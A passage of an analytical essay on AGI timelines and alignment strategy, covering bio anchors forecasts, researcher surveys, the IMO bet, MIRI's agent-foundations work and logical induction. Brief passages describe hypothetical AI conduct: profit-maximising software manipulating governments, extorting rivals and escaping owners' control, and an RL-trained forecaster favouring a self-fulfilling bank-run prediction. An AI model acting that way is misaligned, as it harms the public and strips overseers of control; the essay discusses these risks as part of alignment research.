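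Karnofsky's reading also fits the argument better than it fits the published numbers. A bound is a date by which AGI should arrive, but Cotra gave a full probability distribution centred near 2050, and people used it as a forecast.

A commenter named David Schneider-Joseph later found a more specific problem, which Scott Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had guessed that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten, by looking at how human inventions compare with nature's, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of those comparisons contain no information about algorithms. They would have given much the same answer for the algorithms of 2000 or 2040, which cannot all be equally good. Yudkowsky had said that nobody could estimate this number without knowing the methods, and Cotra's estimate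 used hardly any information about them.

### Which parameter went wrong

Alexander (2026) reviewed how the model had done in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He thinks Cotra got the hard parts right. AI did improve mainly through larger training runs, and companies did build the data centres. But most people who follow the subject now expect AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and Cotra had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

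Alexander relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's measurements. The first figure in the middle column below is worked out from the other two.

| Yearly growth | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

About three quarters of the error, on a logarithmic scale, comes from the estimate of algorithmic progress. In the one-line calculation, correcting only the growth of physical compute moves the date from 2042 to 2038, correcting only algorithmic progress moves it to 2033, and correcting both moves it to 2032.

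Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this parameter than on any other. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of about 32 months, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but could not yet aim directly at transformative AI. Alexander thinks she should have assumed a halving time shorter than 16 months. AlexNet's score was an easy target by 2019, and algorithms seem to improve faster on hard targets, perhaps because good designs help more at large scale.

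He is more certain about the rate of algorithmic progress than the evidence allows. Even the repaired model depends mostly on this rate, which researchers still dispute, with estimates ranging from 1.57 to 60 times a year. The one-line calculation predicts AGI in 2036 if it uses the lowest estimate and the measured growth in compute. If it uses the highest, which describes developers catching up with the leaders, AGI should have arrived in 2025.

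By Alexander's figures, compute supplied only a little over half of the growth in effective compute. Much of what these studies count as algorithmic progress came from better data and small adjustments, so the compute model may have failed because Cotra underestimated engineering more than insight.

Some readers suspected instead that Cotra was influenced by how the forecast would sound. A date much earlier than 2050 would have seemed strange in 2020, and if she had used a higher figure for algorithms, she might have adjusted something else to keep the result respectable. Alexander came to doubt this because Cotra had only one directly usable study to work from. She later revised her forecast to 2040, mostly because of further thought and discussion, which shows at least that a reasonable version of the model could give an earlier date.

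Alexander and his critics disagree most about Yudkowsky. In Alexander's view, no new paradigm had appeared by 2026, so Yudkowsky's reason for distrusting the model had not been borne out. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AGI would come before 2050, either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because people would find something better while they waited. That argument has held up well, though it doesn't help predict which of the two will happen.

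A reply on LessWrong, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, argues that the shift did come, with models that use far more compute while answering. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas earlier generations had each taken about a hundred times more than the last, yet AI progress still sped up. The reply concedes that the new models didn't feel like as large a change as the move from recurrent networks to transformers. The two sides therefore largely agree about what happened but disagree about how big an idea must be to count as a shift.

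The same reply makes a better point about the form of Cotra's model. If an estimate has five steps and each is wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically wrong by a factor of about five, which is respectable for a guess. But if one step is wrong by a factor of a million, the result is useless however carefully the modeller did the others. Averaging several anchors helps only if at least some of them are actually related to the answer.

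It concludes that a forecast should be judged by whether it was correct, and that Cotra's was bad and Yudkowsky's much better. But the date of AGI is still unknown, so everyone in this debate is judging an old forecast by newer ones. A forecast's inputs are a fairer test. Cotra published numbers for several inputs and was close on spending and the price of compute. Yudkowsky published no distribution over dates that anyone could score.

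### What AI researchers think drives progress

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023, all of whom had recently published at one of six leading venues. In one question about the sources of progress, respondents estimated how much slower AI would have progressed over the past decade with only half as much of one input. The inputs were researchers' effort, the fall in the cost of compute, work on training data, funding, and progress in algorithms.

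The respondents thought AI progress would have suffered most if the cost of compute had fallen half as much, and least if researchers' effort or progress in algorithms had been halved. This favours scale only slightly, because the answers for the five inputs were fairly similar. Grace and colleagues took them as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of AI progress.

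It's hard to know how the respondents interpreted halving an input. If the price of compute fell a hundredfold in ten years, half of that could mean a fiftyfold fall, which would have set the field back by a year and a half, or a tenfold fall, which would have set it back by five years. Unusually many respondents answered that halving an input would have made no difference or would have wiped out all progress, and Grace and colleagues suspected that some had misunderstood the question. The inputs also overlap, since funding buys both compute and researchers, and researchers produce the algorithms.

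Other parts of the survey show how much wording can matter. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same chance that every occupation would be automated by 2116, though the two outcomes sound nearly the same. The change in wording moved the date by almost 70 years, much more than the five inputs would need to differ for the difference to be meaningful.

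AAAI (2025), a report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, is the survey that sceptics of scaling cite most often. Of those who answered, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presented this as doubt about language models, but the question was broader and covered every current approach.

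The well-known 76% figure comes from a small sample. The AAAI survey had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students. Two thirds gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research group, so the people who train the largest models were probably a small minority. Respondents also chose which themes to answer questions on. About 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other AI with a physical body. If the AGI questions drew a similar share, the 76% is a share of roughly 150 to 260 people who were interested enough to answer.

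The wording also doesn't specify the size of the missing idea. Someone who expected one more advance like the transformer could answer "unlikely", and so could someone who thought neural networks were a dead end. Many respondents seem to have been closer to the second view, since 62% of those who answered on reasoning thought AI would need to be at least half symbolic, meaning built on explicit rules and logic, to reason at a human level. The reasoning models that succeeded over the following year and a half don't fit that description, although some use symbolic tools to check their work.

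Researchers also have a poor record on how fast AI will improve. In 2023 Grace and colleagues' respondents expected AI to take about 22 years to be able to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. If even a few of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026 meet that standard, this estimate was almost two decades too long. The respondents also expected AI to need 19 years to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper, and Kirgis and colleagues' tests of AI agents suggest this is still difficult. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys both experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

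*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* uses professional forecasters' predictions from a tournament as inputs to Cotra's model. The forecasters' own dates for transformative AI were later than the dates the model gave with their inputs, so they must have distrusted the model itself. Some of those inputs, including the cost of the largest training run by 2024, had already turned out wrong.

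A record of underestimating the speed of progress is some reason to discount experts who doubt scaling, since people often expect slow progress because they believe something is missing. It is weaker evidence that these experts are wrong, because they may have misjudged a test, as with Winograd schemas, and still be right that something is missing.

### The mathematics olympiad

The best-known bet between alignment researchers concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems. In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed whether an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025. According to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest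 problem in one of those years.

Yudkowsky and Christiano staked reputation rather than money, and Christiano calculated how much each stood to gain. If the event happened, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08), or one bit of credit, because he had given it twice the probability Christiano had. If it didn't, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both announced experimental language models that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. In an announcement reproduced in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, OpenAI's Alexander Wei said that its model had worked under the students' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet, and had written its proofs in ordinary language. He also said that OpenAI had not relied on task-specific methods. The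 two men had at different times mentioned the end of 2025 and the date of the contest as deadlines, which caused some confusion. Christiano wanted to settle the bet on the stricter date, and a prediction market on the question resolved to yes with his agreement.

So Yudkowsky won his bit. Christiano's more confident prediction, that no AI would solve the hardest problem, seems to have held, since both models failed on it. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest had warned him that his probabilities, 4% for the hardest problem and 8% for a gold medal, were much too close together, because a machine could win gold by solving problems that suit machines.

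Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) makes a related complaint about the outcome. The five problems that the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any that AI had solved. This unlucky choice of problems left almost nothing in between, where a real improvement would have shown. A slightly harder fifth problem could have given Christiano the win, even with the same models.

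Neither man's forecast was the best available. One early trader brought the prediction market down from 58% to 40%. By Christiano's method, a forecaster at 40% beats Yudkowsky by 1.3 bits, a larger margin than Yudkowsky's over Christiano.

The result also fits poorly with the usual picture of the two men. The winning systems were language models with reinforcement learning, the sort of "prosaic AI" that Christiano had taken seriously and Yudkowsky had doubted. Christiano was right about the method, yet he was the one who underestimated how quickly it would progress.

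Before the outcome, he had written that the bet tested an intuition about a field in which he had never worked, and had little to do with "deep facts about intelligence". As far as he could tell, he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems. He did expect a gold medal to change his mind on timing, and said it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He said it might also raise his probability of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort matters more than slow, smooth scaling. That last point touches on the source of progress, but it concerns how evenly progress comes, and someone who thinks scale is enough could accept it.

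### Events that several theories predicted

Christiano's bits are a case of a general rule. If two theories A and B give an event different probabilities, then seeing the event changes the odds between them as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(event given A) / P(event given B)

The olympiad result doubles the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's judgment over Christiano's. Moving from even odds to 99 to 1 would take about seven such results, all independent and all going the same way. The result is much weaker evidence on whether capability comes from scale or insight. Ines could have reasoned that olympiad problems resemble published ones, that companies can generate practice problems by the million, and that mathematicians can check the answers. She might then have given a gold medal the same probability as someone who thinks that scale is enough. In that case the ratio would be one, and the result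 would not favour either view.

The arrival of AGI might not settle the question either. If it came in 2030, the repaired version of Cotra's model would have predicted it, and so would Yudkowsky's argument that some route would work before 2050. Even the Median Group's model would allow it, if its user had started with a share of 88%. Ruth and Omar, who both expect scaling to work but disagree about whether trained networks can ever be safe, would have made the same forecast from the beginning.

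A forecast can distinguish between these views only if it specifies the method as well as the result. In 2020 someone could have bet on how well a model would do at competition mathematics if it used a hundred times GPT-3's compute and was trained only to predict text. GPT-4.5 was a fairly close test of this, and on AIME it scored higher than GPT-4o but far lower than a small reasoning model. Bets that more text-prediction training would keep improving results and that a new kind of training would overtake it would both have won.

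Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for better questions. Yudkowsky named events he thought more likely in Christiano's picture of the future than in his own, including a four-year doubling of the world economy before AI transforms everything, and a training run that costs $10 trillion. These events bear on how gradual the change will be, but the questions may not resolve until it is nearly over. They also looked for claims that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make surprising predictions of his own, but found no clear disagreement that would resolve in time.

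## Whether the case for alignment theory depends on how AGI is built

Supporters of alignment theory have given several accounts of what it is for, and the success of scaling weakens some of them much more than others. A researcher who thought that nobody could build AGI without a theory of intelligence has to rethink that whole position if scaling alone produces AGI. A researcher who expected scaling to work and wants a theory of goals anyway may not have to change anything, but still needs the theory to apply to the networks that companies actually train, and needs it in time.

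### The rocket analogy

The best-known account is a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky, which MIRI published in 2018. It takes place in a world where people have built aircraft and simple rockets by trial and error but have never discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Beth, who works at an institute for the mathematics of rocketry, worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon won't get there, and that nobody knows where to point it instead. Alfonso thinks the pilot can keep the Moon in view and steer toward it.

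Beth's institute studies how to fire a ball from an ideal cannon, on a perfectly round Earth with no air, so that it circles the planet forever. Alfonso objects that nobody will travel to space by cannon. Beth agrees, but she thinks anyone who could plan a flight to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so she is alarmed that nobody can solve it. Her colleagues are also developing the beginnings of calculus by adding up lots of tiny arrows, which Alfonso sees as a pointless side issue. The counterparts in MIRI's research are "tiling" agents, which build successors with the same goals, and logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted.

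Beth thinks that if she could prove a rocket would reach the Moon in a perfect vacuum, engineers could add steering jets and it might get there in real life. She doesn't expect mathematics to guarantee success, but without that much understanding she puts the chance at about zero, however plausible the design sounds.

None of this requires theory to play any part in building the rocket. Alfonso is the one who doubts that aircraft will fly as high as weather balloons within a century, and Beth's problem becomes more urgent if engineers get a powerful rocket by tinkering. The analogy therefore supports Omar's position but not Lena's.

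The dialogue assumes that the same laws govern cannonballs and rockets, so results about one apply to the other. Nobody has shown that this is true of a theoretical ideal reasoner and a network with a trillion parameters. The history of astronomy also supports pure theory less than the dialogue suggests. Newton had Kepler's description of the planets' orbits, which rested on decades of observations by Tycho Brahe. If astronomy is the model, alignment theorists should want as much data on trained networks as they can get.

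One defender of agent foundations answers that astronomy is the wrong model, and compares the theorist to someone who suspects, before differential equations are known, that cooling coffee, pendulums and economies all obey one kind of equation. Measuring more coffee might teach that person a lot about coffee but nothing about the general kind of equation. The defender admits that this general kind may not exist, which is also the main risk for the theorists.

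Other readers complained that the dialogue doesn't explain why researchers should solve the problem in advance, since real rocket engineers can miss and try again. MIRI's case also needs the premise that the first serious failure of a very capable AI might leave no chance to try again. That premise doesn't depend on how people build the AI either.

### Theory that adds safety and theory that adds capability

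Soares gives two examples of how the research might succeed, interval arithmetic and probability theory, which would require different things of whoever builds AGI. People add interval arithmetic to a calculation they already know how to do. If x lies between 1.9 and 2.1, the computer calculates that √x lies between about 1.37 and 1.45, and the user can rely on those bounds. A theory of alignment like this would be most useful if companies already knew how to build AGI, as they would if scaling were enough.

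The same example shows how a correct theory could still disappoint. Simple interval arithmetic calculates x − x by subtracting the bounds as if the two x's could differ, so the result is "between −0.2 and 0.2", even though x − x is always 0. The guarantee is correct but looser than necessary, and after millions of operations the bounds can become too wide to be useful. A guarantee about a large network could be loose in the same way.

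Probability theory helped people discover machine learning, so a theory of that sort would change what they build. This takes time. MIRI accepted that if deep learning was already close to AGI, most of the value of its work would have to come from applying it directly to deep-learning systems. Its published theories were a long way from that in 2018. Soares wrote that machine learning researchers didn't use logical induction, MIRI's theory of logical uncertainty, and weren't supposed to. He compared such work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, which were little use to most scientists until Maxwell condensed them into a few equations. (Faraday had filled them with experiments.)

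MIRI had a second programme, Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems. According to a comment in the online discussion *miri update and fundraising case*, it was based on the assumptions that AGI might arrive soon and might be no more principled than deep learning. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) reports that the institute was spending less effort on the programme by the end of 2017. MIRI still considered its problems highly important but had found them less obviously tractable than its other work. MIRI therefore cut back the programme best suited to AGI built by scaling neural networks in the same year that it came to think such AGI more likely.

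### Four arguments under three conditions

In *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (2020), Issa Rice complained that people arguing about MIRI's research often didn't know what they disagreed about. (HRAD stands for "highly reliable agent designs", a name for much the same work as agent foundations.) Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, separate four arguments for it:

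- Incidental utility: the research does some good, whether or not it is the best use of anyone's time. Wei Dai, for example, thinks decision theory can reveal how an AI with a flawed way of making decisions might fail.
- Deconfusion: people need clearer concepts of agency and reasoning to have any hope of aligning AGI, even if they never find an exact theory.
- Precise specification: an exact theory would let people build an aligned AGI from the ground up.
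- Prediction: an exact theory would let people forecast roughly what any agent will do, even one whose workings they can't read.

Precise specification and prediction are easy to confuse, but logic separates them. Let P(x) mean that people understand the AI system x well enough to predict how it will act. The two arguments promise

precise specification: ∃x P(x)

prediction: ∀x P(x)

where ∃ means "for at least one" and ∀ means "for every". With precise specification, engineers have to build the particular system that the theory describes. With prediction, they can build whatever they like and use the theory to examine it.

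Rice and Manheim also give a logical formula for when this research would deserve priority. It requires that AI safety matters, that research on the safety of machine learning looks unpromising, and that deconfusion, precise specification or prediction works. The formula has no term for time or for whether AGI comes from insight or scale, though both affect whether anyone can use the theory, as the table shows.

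| Argument | What it assumes about building AGI | If AGI needs a paradigm that theory helps to find | If scaled networks are enough | If scaled networks find the next paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Nothing | Holds | Holds where networks share the failures it studies | Holds, though AI may do the work sooner |
| Deconfusion | Nothing, if its concepts fit every design | Strong, since builders would share the concepts | Depends on whether the concepts fit trained networks | Strong, since people must judge designs they didn't invent |
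| Precise specification | Builders follow the theory | Strongest | Fails unless builders give up their networks | Possible, if AI fills in the design and people can check it |
| Prediction | Nothing | Holds, but asks more than necessary | Most useful, if such a theory exists | Most useful, for the same reason |

The success of scaling weakens the case for precise specification most. A company with a working network and close competitors would have to abandon that network for a design that even the design's inventors didn't expect to be faster or cheaper. This was less of a problem for Yudkowsky in 2006, because he thought building any AGI would take enough mastery of rationality to make "a complete working rationalist out of toothpicks and rubber bands". If that had been true, nobody could have reached AGI without the theory.

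Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy had the more practical worry that a precise theory of safe agents could turn out to be of no use to people building AI. Theorists already have an exact description of an ideal agent, AIXI, which weighs every computable world it might be in and chooses the action with the best expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, and it doesn't seem to have helped anyone with real AI systems.

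Prediction would gain most from the success of scaling because it applies to networks that nobody designed by hand. The alignment researcher John Wentworth is working toward a predictive theory that he compares to statistical mechanics, which adds nothing in principle to the laws that govern single atoms but lets physicists calculate properties of a gas that they could never work out atom by atom. Someone with all the parameters of a network similarly has every low-level fact but little idea of what those facts imply about the network's behavior. Alan Turing's 1936 work rules out a method that predicts the behavior of every program, so a useful theory would have to be approximate or limited to the kinds of agent that training tends to produce.

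Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made this argument, although some critics seem to attribute it to MIRI. MIRI's staff mostly argued for deconfusion, so their case depends on whether concepts from the study of ideal agents fit trained networks. Rohin Shah thinks MIRI's theories will always be too imprecise to support further layers of theory, and that too many steps lie between such a theory and a safer AI. If each of four steps had a 70% chance of working, the chance that all four worked would be 24%. A supporter of the research replied that rationality may be more like fitness in biology than like momentum. Biologists find fitness very useful without agreeing on how exact or fundamental it is.

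Richard Ngo's objection is harder to answer. He points out that experiments on networks can also make people less confused. Evidence that scaling works strengthens his point, because it suggests that the networks people can experiment on now resemble the systems they will eventually have to align.

The argument from incidental utility is the safest but the least interesting, because it doesn't help us decide how much theory is worth doing. Dai stopped working on decision theory partly because he feared it might advance AI more than it advanced safety. There is less reason for that fear if scaling networks is enough to produce AGI, because AI developers would have little need for his ideas.

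If scaled networks are to find the next paradigm, people first have to trust the networks doing the research, so they need a way to align ordinary networks even if AGI turns out to be something else. Theory still matters in this case, because a program can check a proof about ideal agents but not whether the proof's definitions capture what people mean by a goal. If an AI proposed a new design and argued that it was safe, people who were confused about goals would have trouble judging the argument.

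### A forecaster inside the world it forecasts

Embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, is a good test of whether the concepts fit. Suppose a widely trusted AI publishes the probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run this month. Depositors read the forecast and react to it, so the true probability depends on p. If we call it f(p), an accurate forecast has to satisfy

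p = f(p)

Suppose depositors stay calm when the forecast is below 50%, which leaves a 5% chance of a run, but rush to withdraw when it is higher, which makes a run 98% likely. Then 5% and 98% are both accurate forecasts, so the AI can't use accuracy to choose between them. Sometimes no forecast is accurate. If drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast says it will probably be jammed, and otherwise crowd onto it, their reaction can make any forecast wrong. When the probability of the event changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one accurate forecast exists. Mathematicians call such a forecast a fixed point. In 2017, MIRI reported that its decision theory had begun to use fixed points and probabilities in place of proofs.

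This problem doesn't arise while a network learns to predict old text. People wrote the text before the network existed, so the network's output can't change the right answer. The network is therefore in the same position as the textbook agent that looks at the world from outside.

The problem does arise if developers use reinforcement learning to reward the network for the accuracy of forecasts that people act on. Suppose the penalty is the logarithmic loss used to train language models. The average loss is then 0.20 nats for a forecast of 5% and 0.10 for a forecast of 98%, because the outcome is closer to certain in the second case. Training would therefore favour the 98% forecast, which causes the run.

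At least this part of embedded agency still applies to trained networks, but as a problem for the people who have to predict and control them. Someone who writes an agent by hand has to decide how it will reason about itself. A trained network needs no such rule, because training gives it whatever habits worked, much as evolution gave people habits for living in the world they think about. Self-reference therefore doesn't stop a network from becoming capable, so it doesn't support Ines's view that AGI needs a new way of learning.

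The example doesn't show that developers need a large theory, though. It took one equation to see the danger, and they could avoid it by rewarding only forecasts that they keep secret until the month is over. An ordinary machine learning researcher could have thought of both the equation and the fix.

In 2018, Soares drew a related distinction between systems that reason about the real world and systems like AlphaGo, which reasons only about a Go board. Nobody needs to worry that AlphaGo will take over the world, even with an implausible amount of compute. He thought that some alignment problems begin only when a system reasons about the real world, though he admitted that he couldn't say exactly what that means. He counted a hunter-gatherer's ideas about forest spirits but not reasoning about a chessboard, without being able to explain why. Language models seem to reason about the real world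 in this sense, since the text they learn from describes it, including AI and the people who train it. If so, scaling has made it more pressing to work out what such reasoning is, and has also supplied systems on which to study it.

### Christiano's case for known techniques

In November 2016 Paul Christiano argued that alignment research should focus on prosaic AGI, which people would build without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this above 10% without claiming that it would happen, and his argument depends on little more than that.

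Christiano began with why prosaic AGI would be dangerous. Developers would probably train it by reinforcement learning, which optimises a reward that a computer can easily calculate. Profit could serve as that reward, but what people want from a company is too hard to calculate. He imagined companies run by software that maximises profit. They might sell cheaper goods, but they might also manipulate governments and extort rivals, and their owners and the police could lose control of them as they became more powerful. If everyone agreed to use only weakened versions of the software, anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage.

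He then argued that people could start work at once. In 2016 it was already possible to write a program that might become very capable with enough compute and adjustment, but nobody could write one that would reliably do what people want. Building the capable program first wouldn't change this, because by definition researchers would learn nothing new about intelligence from it. It might let them work several times faster, but they would still need the ideas.

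To the objection that nobody knew which network design would win, he answered with a bound. If the most likely design has probability q, then knowing the winner in advance speeds up the work by at most a factor of

1/q

because researchers could have bet on that design anyway. With q at one quarter, ignorance costs them at most a factor of four. Christiano hoped to do better by finding methods that work whatever the details turn out to be.

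He also gave reasons to do this work even if AGI needs new ideas. Whatever people build will probably use many current techniques and share some of their problems, and researchers make more progress when they have a concrete model to work with. He also thought that an hour of alignment work might be worth ten times as much if AGI arrived within 15 years, because few people would have worked on the problem by then, and that an early AGI was more likely to be prosaic. For illustration, suppose AGI has a 10% chance of being prosaic, and that prosaic AGI would always arrive early and any other kind later. Prosaic AGI then has a weight of 0.1 × 10 = 1, against 0.9 for everything else, so it deserves slightly more than half of the effort.

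Christiano knew that some people at MIRI thought aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. He replied that showing a problem has no solution is very hard, because it means ruling out every possible method, and that nobody had an argument nearly that rigorous. If the problem was infeasible, he argued, the world needed to know, because strong evidence could persuade AI researchers to change course or governments to coordinate. The way to get that evidence was to try to solve the problem and see exactly what went wrong.

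The success of scaling has strengthened this argument by raising the probability it starts from, but it hasn't shown that the work will succeed. Ruth, who thinks trained networks may be impossible to align, could accept every step of the argument and still expect the work to produce only a proof of failure, which is what Christiano wanted if alignment turned out to be impossible.

The theorists' main reply is in the rocket dialogue. Steering fins let a pilot correct small errors near the ground, but Beth suspects they will stop working once the rocket is high enough, leaving the pilot no way to turn around. Human feedback might fail in a similar way. It works as long as people can tell a good answer from one that merely looks good, but a more capable system will produce more answers that they can't judge. Another defender compared improving current methods to developing stronger metals for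 a bridge to the Moon. Steel allows a taller tower than iron, but no metal would make the bridge work, because the Moon moves.

This is a good reason to distrust a method whose only support is that it works on today's models, but it is a weaker objection to Christiano, who was looking for methods that don't depend on such details. MIRI seems to have agreed, since its 2018 update called him a top-tier researcher who was taking a straight shot at the core problems. The reply also applies to theory. A test on a small network is at least about a network, and a theorem about ideal agents may not describe a very capable network any better than that test does.

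When the two sides argued about this again in 2021, one critic complained that nobody had ever given a good argument that aligning prosaic AGI was impossible. MIRI's defenders answered that Yudkowsky was claiming only that people almost certainly wouldn't manage it before somebody built AGI, not that it was impossible.

### The argument from time

A correct theory can still arrive too late. Soares later illustrated this with invented numbers. In his example, aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take one person 25 years, and hiring more people wouldn't speed these up because every step depends on the one before.

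If AGI is 26 years away, four people who start now will finish with a year to spare. If something brings AGI two years closer, they will finish a year too late, even if it also completes the other 900 person-years of work. Soares was warning researchers whose work advances both safety and capability, but his example also shows why fast scaling is worse for theory than for experiments, because it takes away years that extra money and staff can't replace.

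Nobody knows whether the real problem contains any steps that take 25 years. The discussion *how to parallelize inherently serial theory work* quotes Soares's historical examples of Einstein's general theory of relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry. Einstein needed about eight years, from 1907 to 1915. Soares thought that skilled alignment researchers don't "stack", since each new one tends to start a separate programme instead of speeding up an existing one. That might mean the work is serial by nature, or only that the field hasn't yet agreed on what the problem is.

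Strictly, this argument depends on when AGI arrives, not on whether its capability comes from insight or scale. Cotra assumed that scale was enough and still estimated a median arrival date of about 2050, which would have left time to develop a theory that took 25 years, starting in 2020. A lucky insight could have produced AGI sooner. Scaling weakened the theorists' case because it advanced capabilities quickly.

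MIRI recognized part of this in 2017, when it wrote that shorter timelines "change what research paths are likely to pay out before we hit AGI". It developed the conclusion further in its 2024 strategy update, after GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. Most of MIRI's researchers had estimated the time to AGI in a poll in autumn 2023, and the median was nine years. MIRI said it had become more pessimistic that technical research would succeed unless policy gave the field more time, and it made policy and public communication higher priorities than research. On this view, the case for theory now depends on an international agreement to halt progress.

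AI might shorten the work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers what happens if research has steps that can't be done in parallel. Adding automated researchers then helps less, and under a strict enough limit progress never becomes explosive. But the systems could become better researchers over time, and theory has few experiments to wait for. A system that did a mathematician's thinking ten times as fast would turn 25 years into two and a half. This would save the theory-first approach only if researchers had such a system, and could trust its work, before someone built an AGI that nobody could align.

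Soares and Yudkowsky have given up on a more basic assumption, that people should attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence. According to a footnote in the 2024 update, both think people should first find ways to make themselves smarter. In another footnote, their colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the new priorities. She thought research was still what MIRI did best in the longer run, and suggested using its experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for safety standards. Regulators could use such a framework well before anyone had a complete theory of alignment.

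## What theory-first alignment programmes produced

Whether a theory of alignment can be developed in time depends partly on how fast theorists have worked so far. For several years, MIRI predicted how much progress it would make in each area of agent foundations and later scored the results. A score of 1 meant "limited" progress, 3 "modest" and 5 "sizable". The table combines MIRI's scores for 2015 and 2016 with those for 2017 from its *2018 research plans and predictions*.

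| Area | Question | Scores for 2015, 2016, 2017 | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalised induction | How can an agent reason about mathematics, and about a world that contains it? | 5, 5, 2 | 3, 5, 2 |
| Decision theory | How should an agent work out what each of its options would lead to? | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Vingean reflection | How can an agent trust a successor smarter than itself? | 3, 4, 4 | 3, 1, 1 |
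| Error tolerance | How can people correct an AI whose designers made mistakes? | 1, 1, 2 | 3, 3, 1 |
| Value specification | How can people give an AI the goals they intend? | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 3, 1 |

MIRI did best on how an ideal agent should reason, and worst on the two areas that deal most directly with getting an AI to do what people want. Soares had expected modest progress on error tolerance in both 2015 and 2016, but it scored 1 in both years. He thought that some confusions clear up only after others have, so a theorist could argue that the work in the first row had to come before the work in the last. The scores can't show whether that is right, but they suggest that the problems in the last row were still far from solved.

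MIRI gave these marks to its own work, and each one reflects only the most important result of the year, so ten modest results count the same as one. The marks also leave out research MIRI didn't expect to publish, which makes them less informative from 2017 on. MIRI was careful about its errors, though. When it merged three of the areas into one, it pointed out that this made its 2016 predictions look more accurate than they were, because one area had done much better than expected and the other two worse.

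### Logical induction

The 5 for 2016 presumably reflects logical induction, MIRI's best-known technical result. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) starts from a gap in probability theory. If statement A implies statement B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose B is the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If B is true, it follows from arithmetic alone, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a perfect reasoner has to be as sure of B as of 1 + 1 = 2. Standard probability theory therefore doesn't let people be unsure about a calculation they haven't finished, as they can be about a coin they haven't seen. Mathematicians are unsure about such things all the time, and nobody had a good account of how they should handle that uncertainty.

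Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market:

- Every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which anyone may buy or sell the share that day.
- A slow source of proofs publishes more theorems each day.
- The traders are computer programs. They see all the prices so far, and the time they take to choose their trades can grow only as a fixed power of the number of days.

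Let Vₙ(W) be what a trader's holdings are worth on day n if the facts are as in world W. The trader exploits the market if the set

{Vₙ(W) : all days n, all worlds W not yet ruled out on day n}

has a lower limit but no upper one. In other words, the trader risks a finite amount and can make unlimited gains. A logical inductor is a set of daily prices that no such trader exploits.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem is proved on day 10, the trader has never risked more than $5. After that the trader makes 50 cents a day forever, so these prices fail the test, and a logical inductor has to raise the price.

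A more useful case is the claim "the nth digit of π is a 7" for very large n. If the market keeps pricing such claims at 5 cents, a trader can keep buying them and gain about 5 cents a share on average, because about one in ten pays a dollar. The trader has to limit how many unsettled shares it holds at once to keep its possible losses bounded. The price, which serves as the market's probability for the claim, must therefore approach 10 cents long before anyone calculates the digits, provided that no fast program can predict them.

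The method also handles statements about itself. For example, a statement might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. It is underpriced at 40 cents, because it is then true, and overpriced at 60 cents, because it is then false. A trader that switched from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents would leave no stable price. But the criterion only considers traders whose orders change smoothly with the price, so at some price they neither buy nor sell, and the price can settle there. The same smoothness assumption ensures that a public forecast of a bank run has at least one accurate value.

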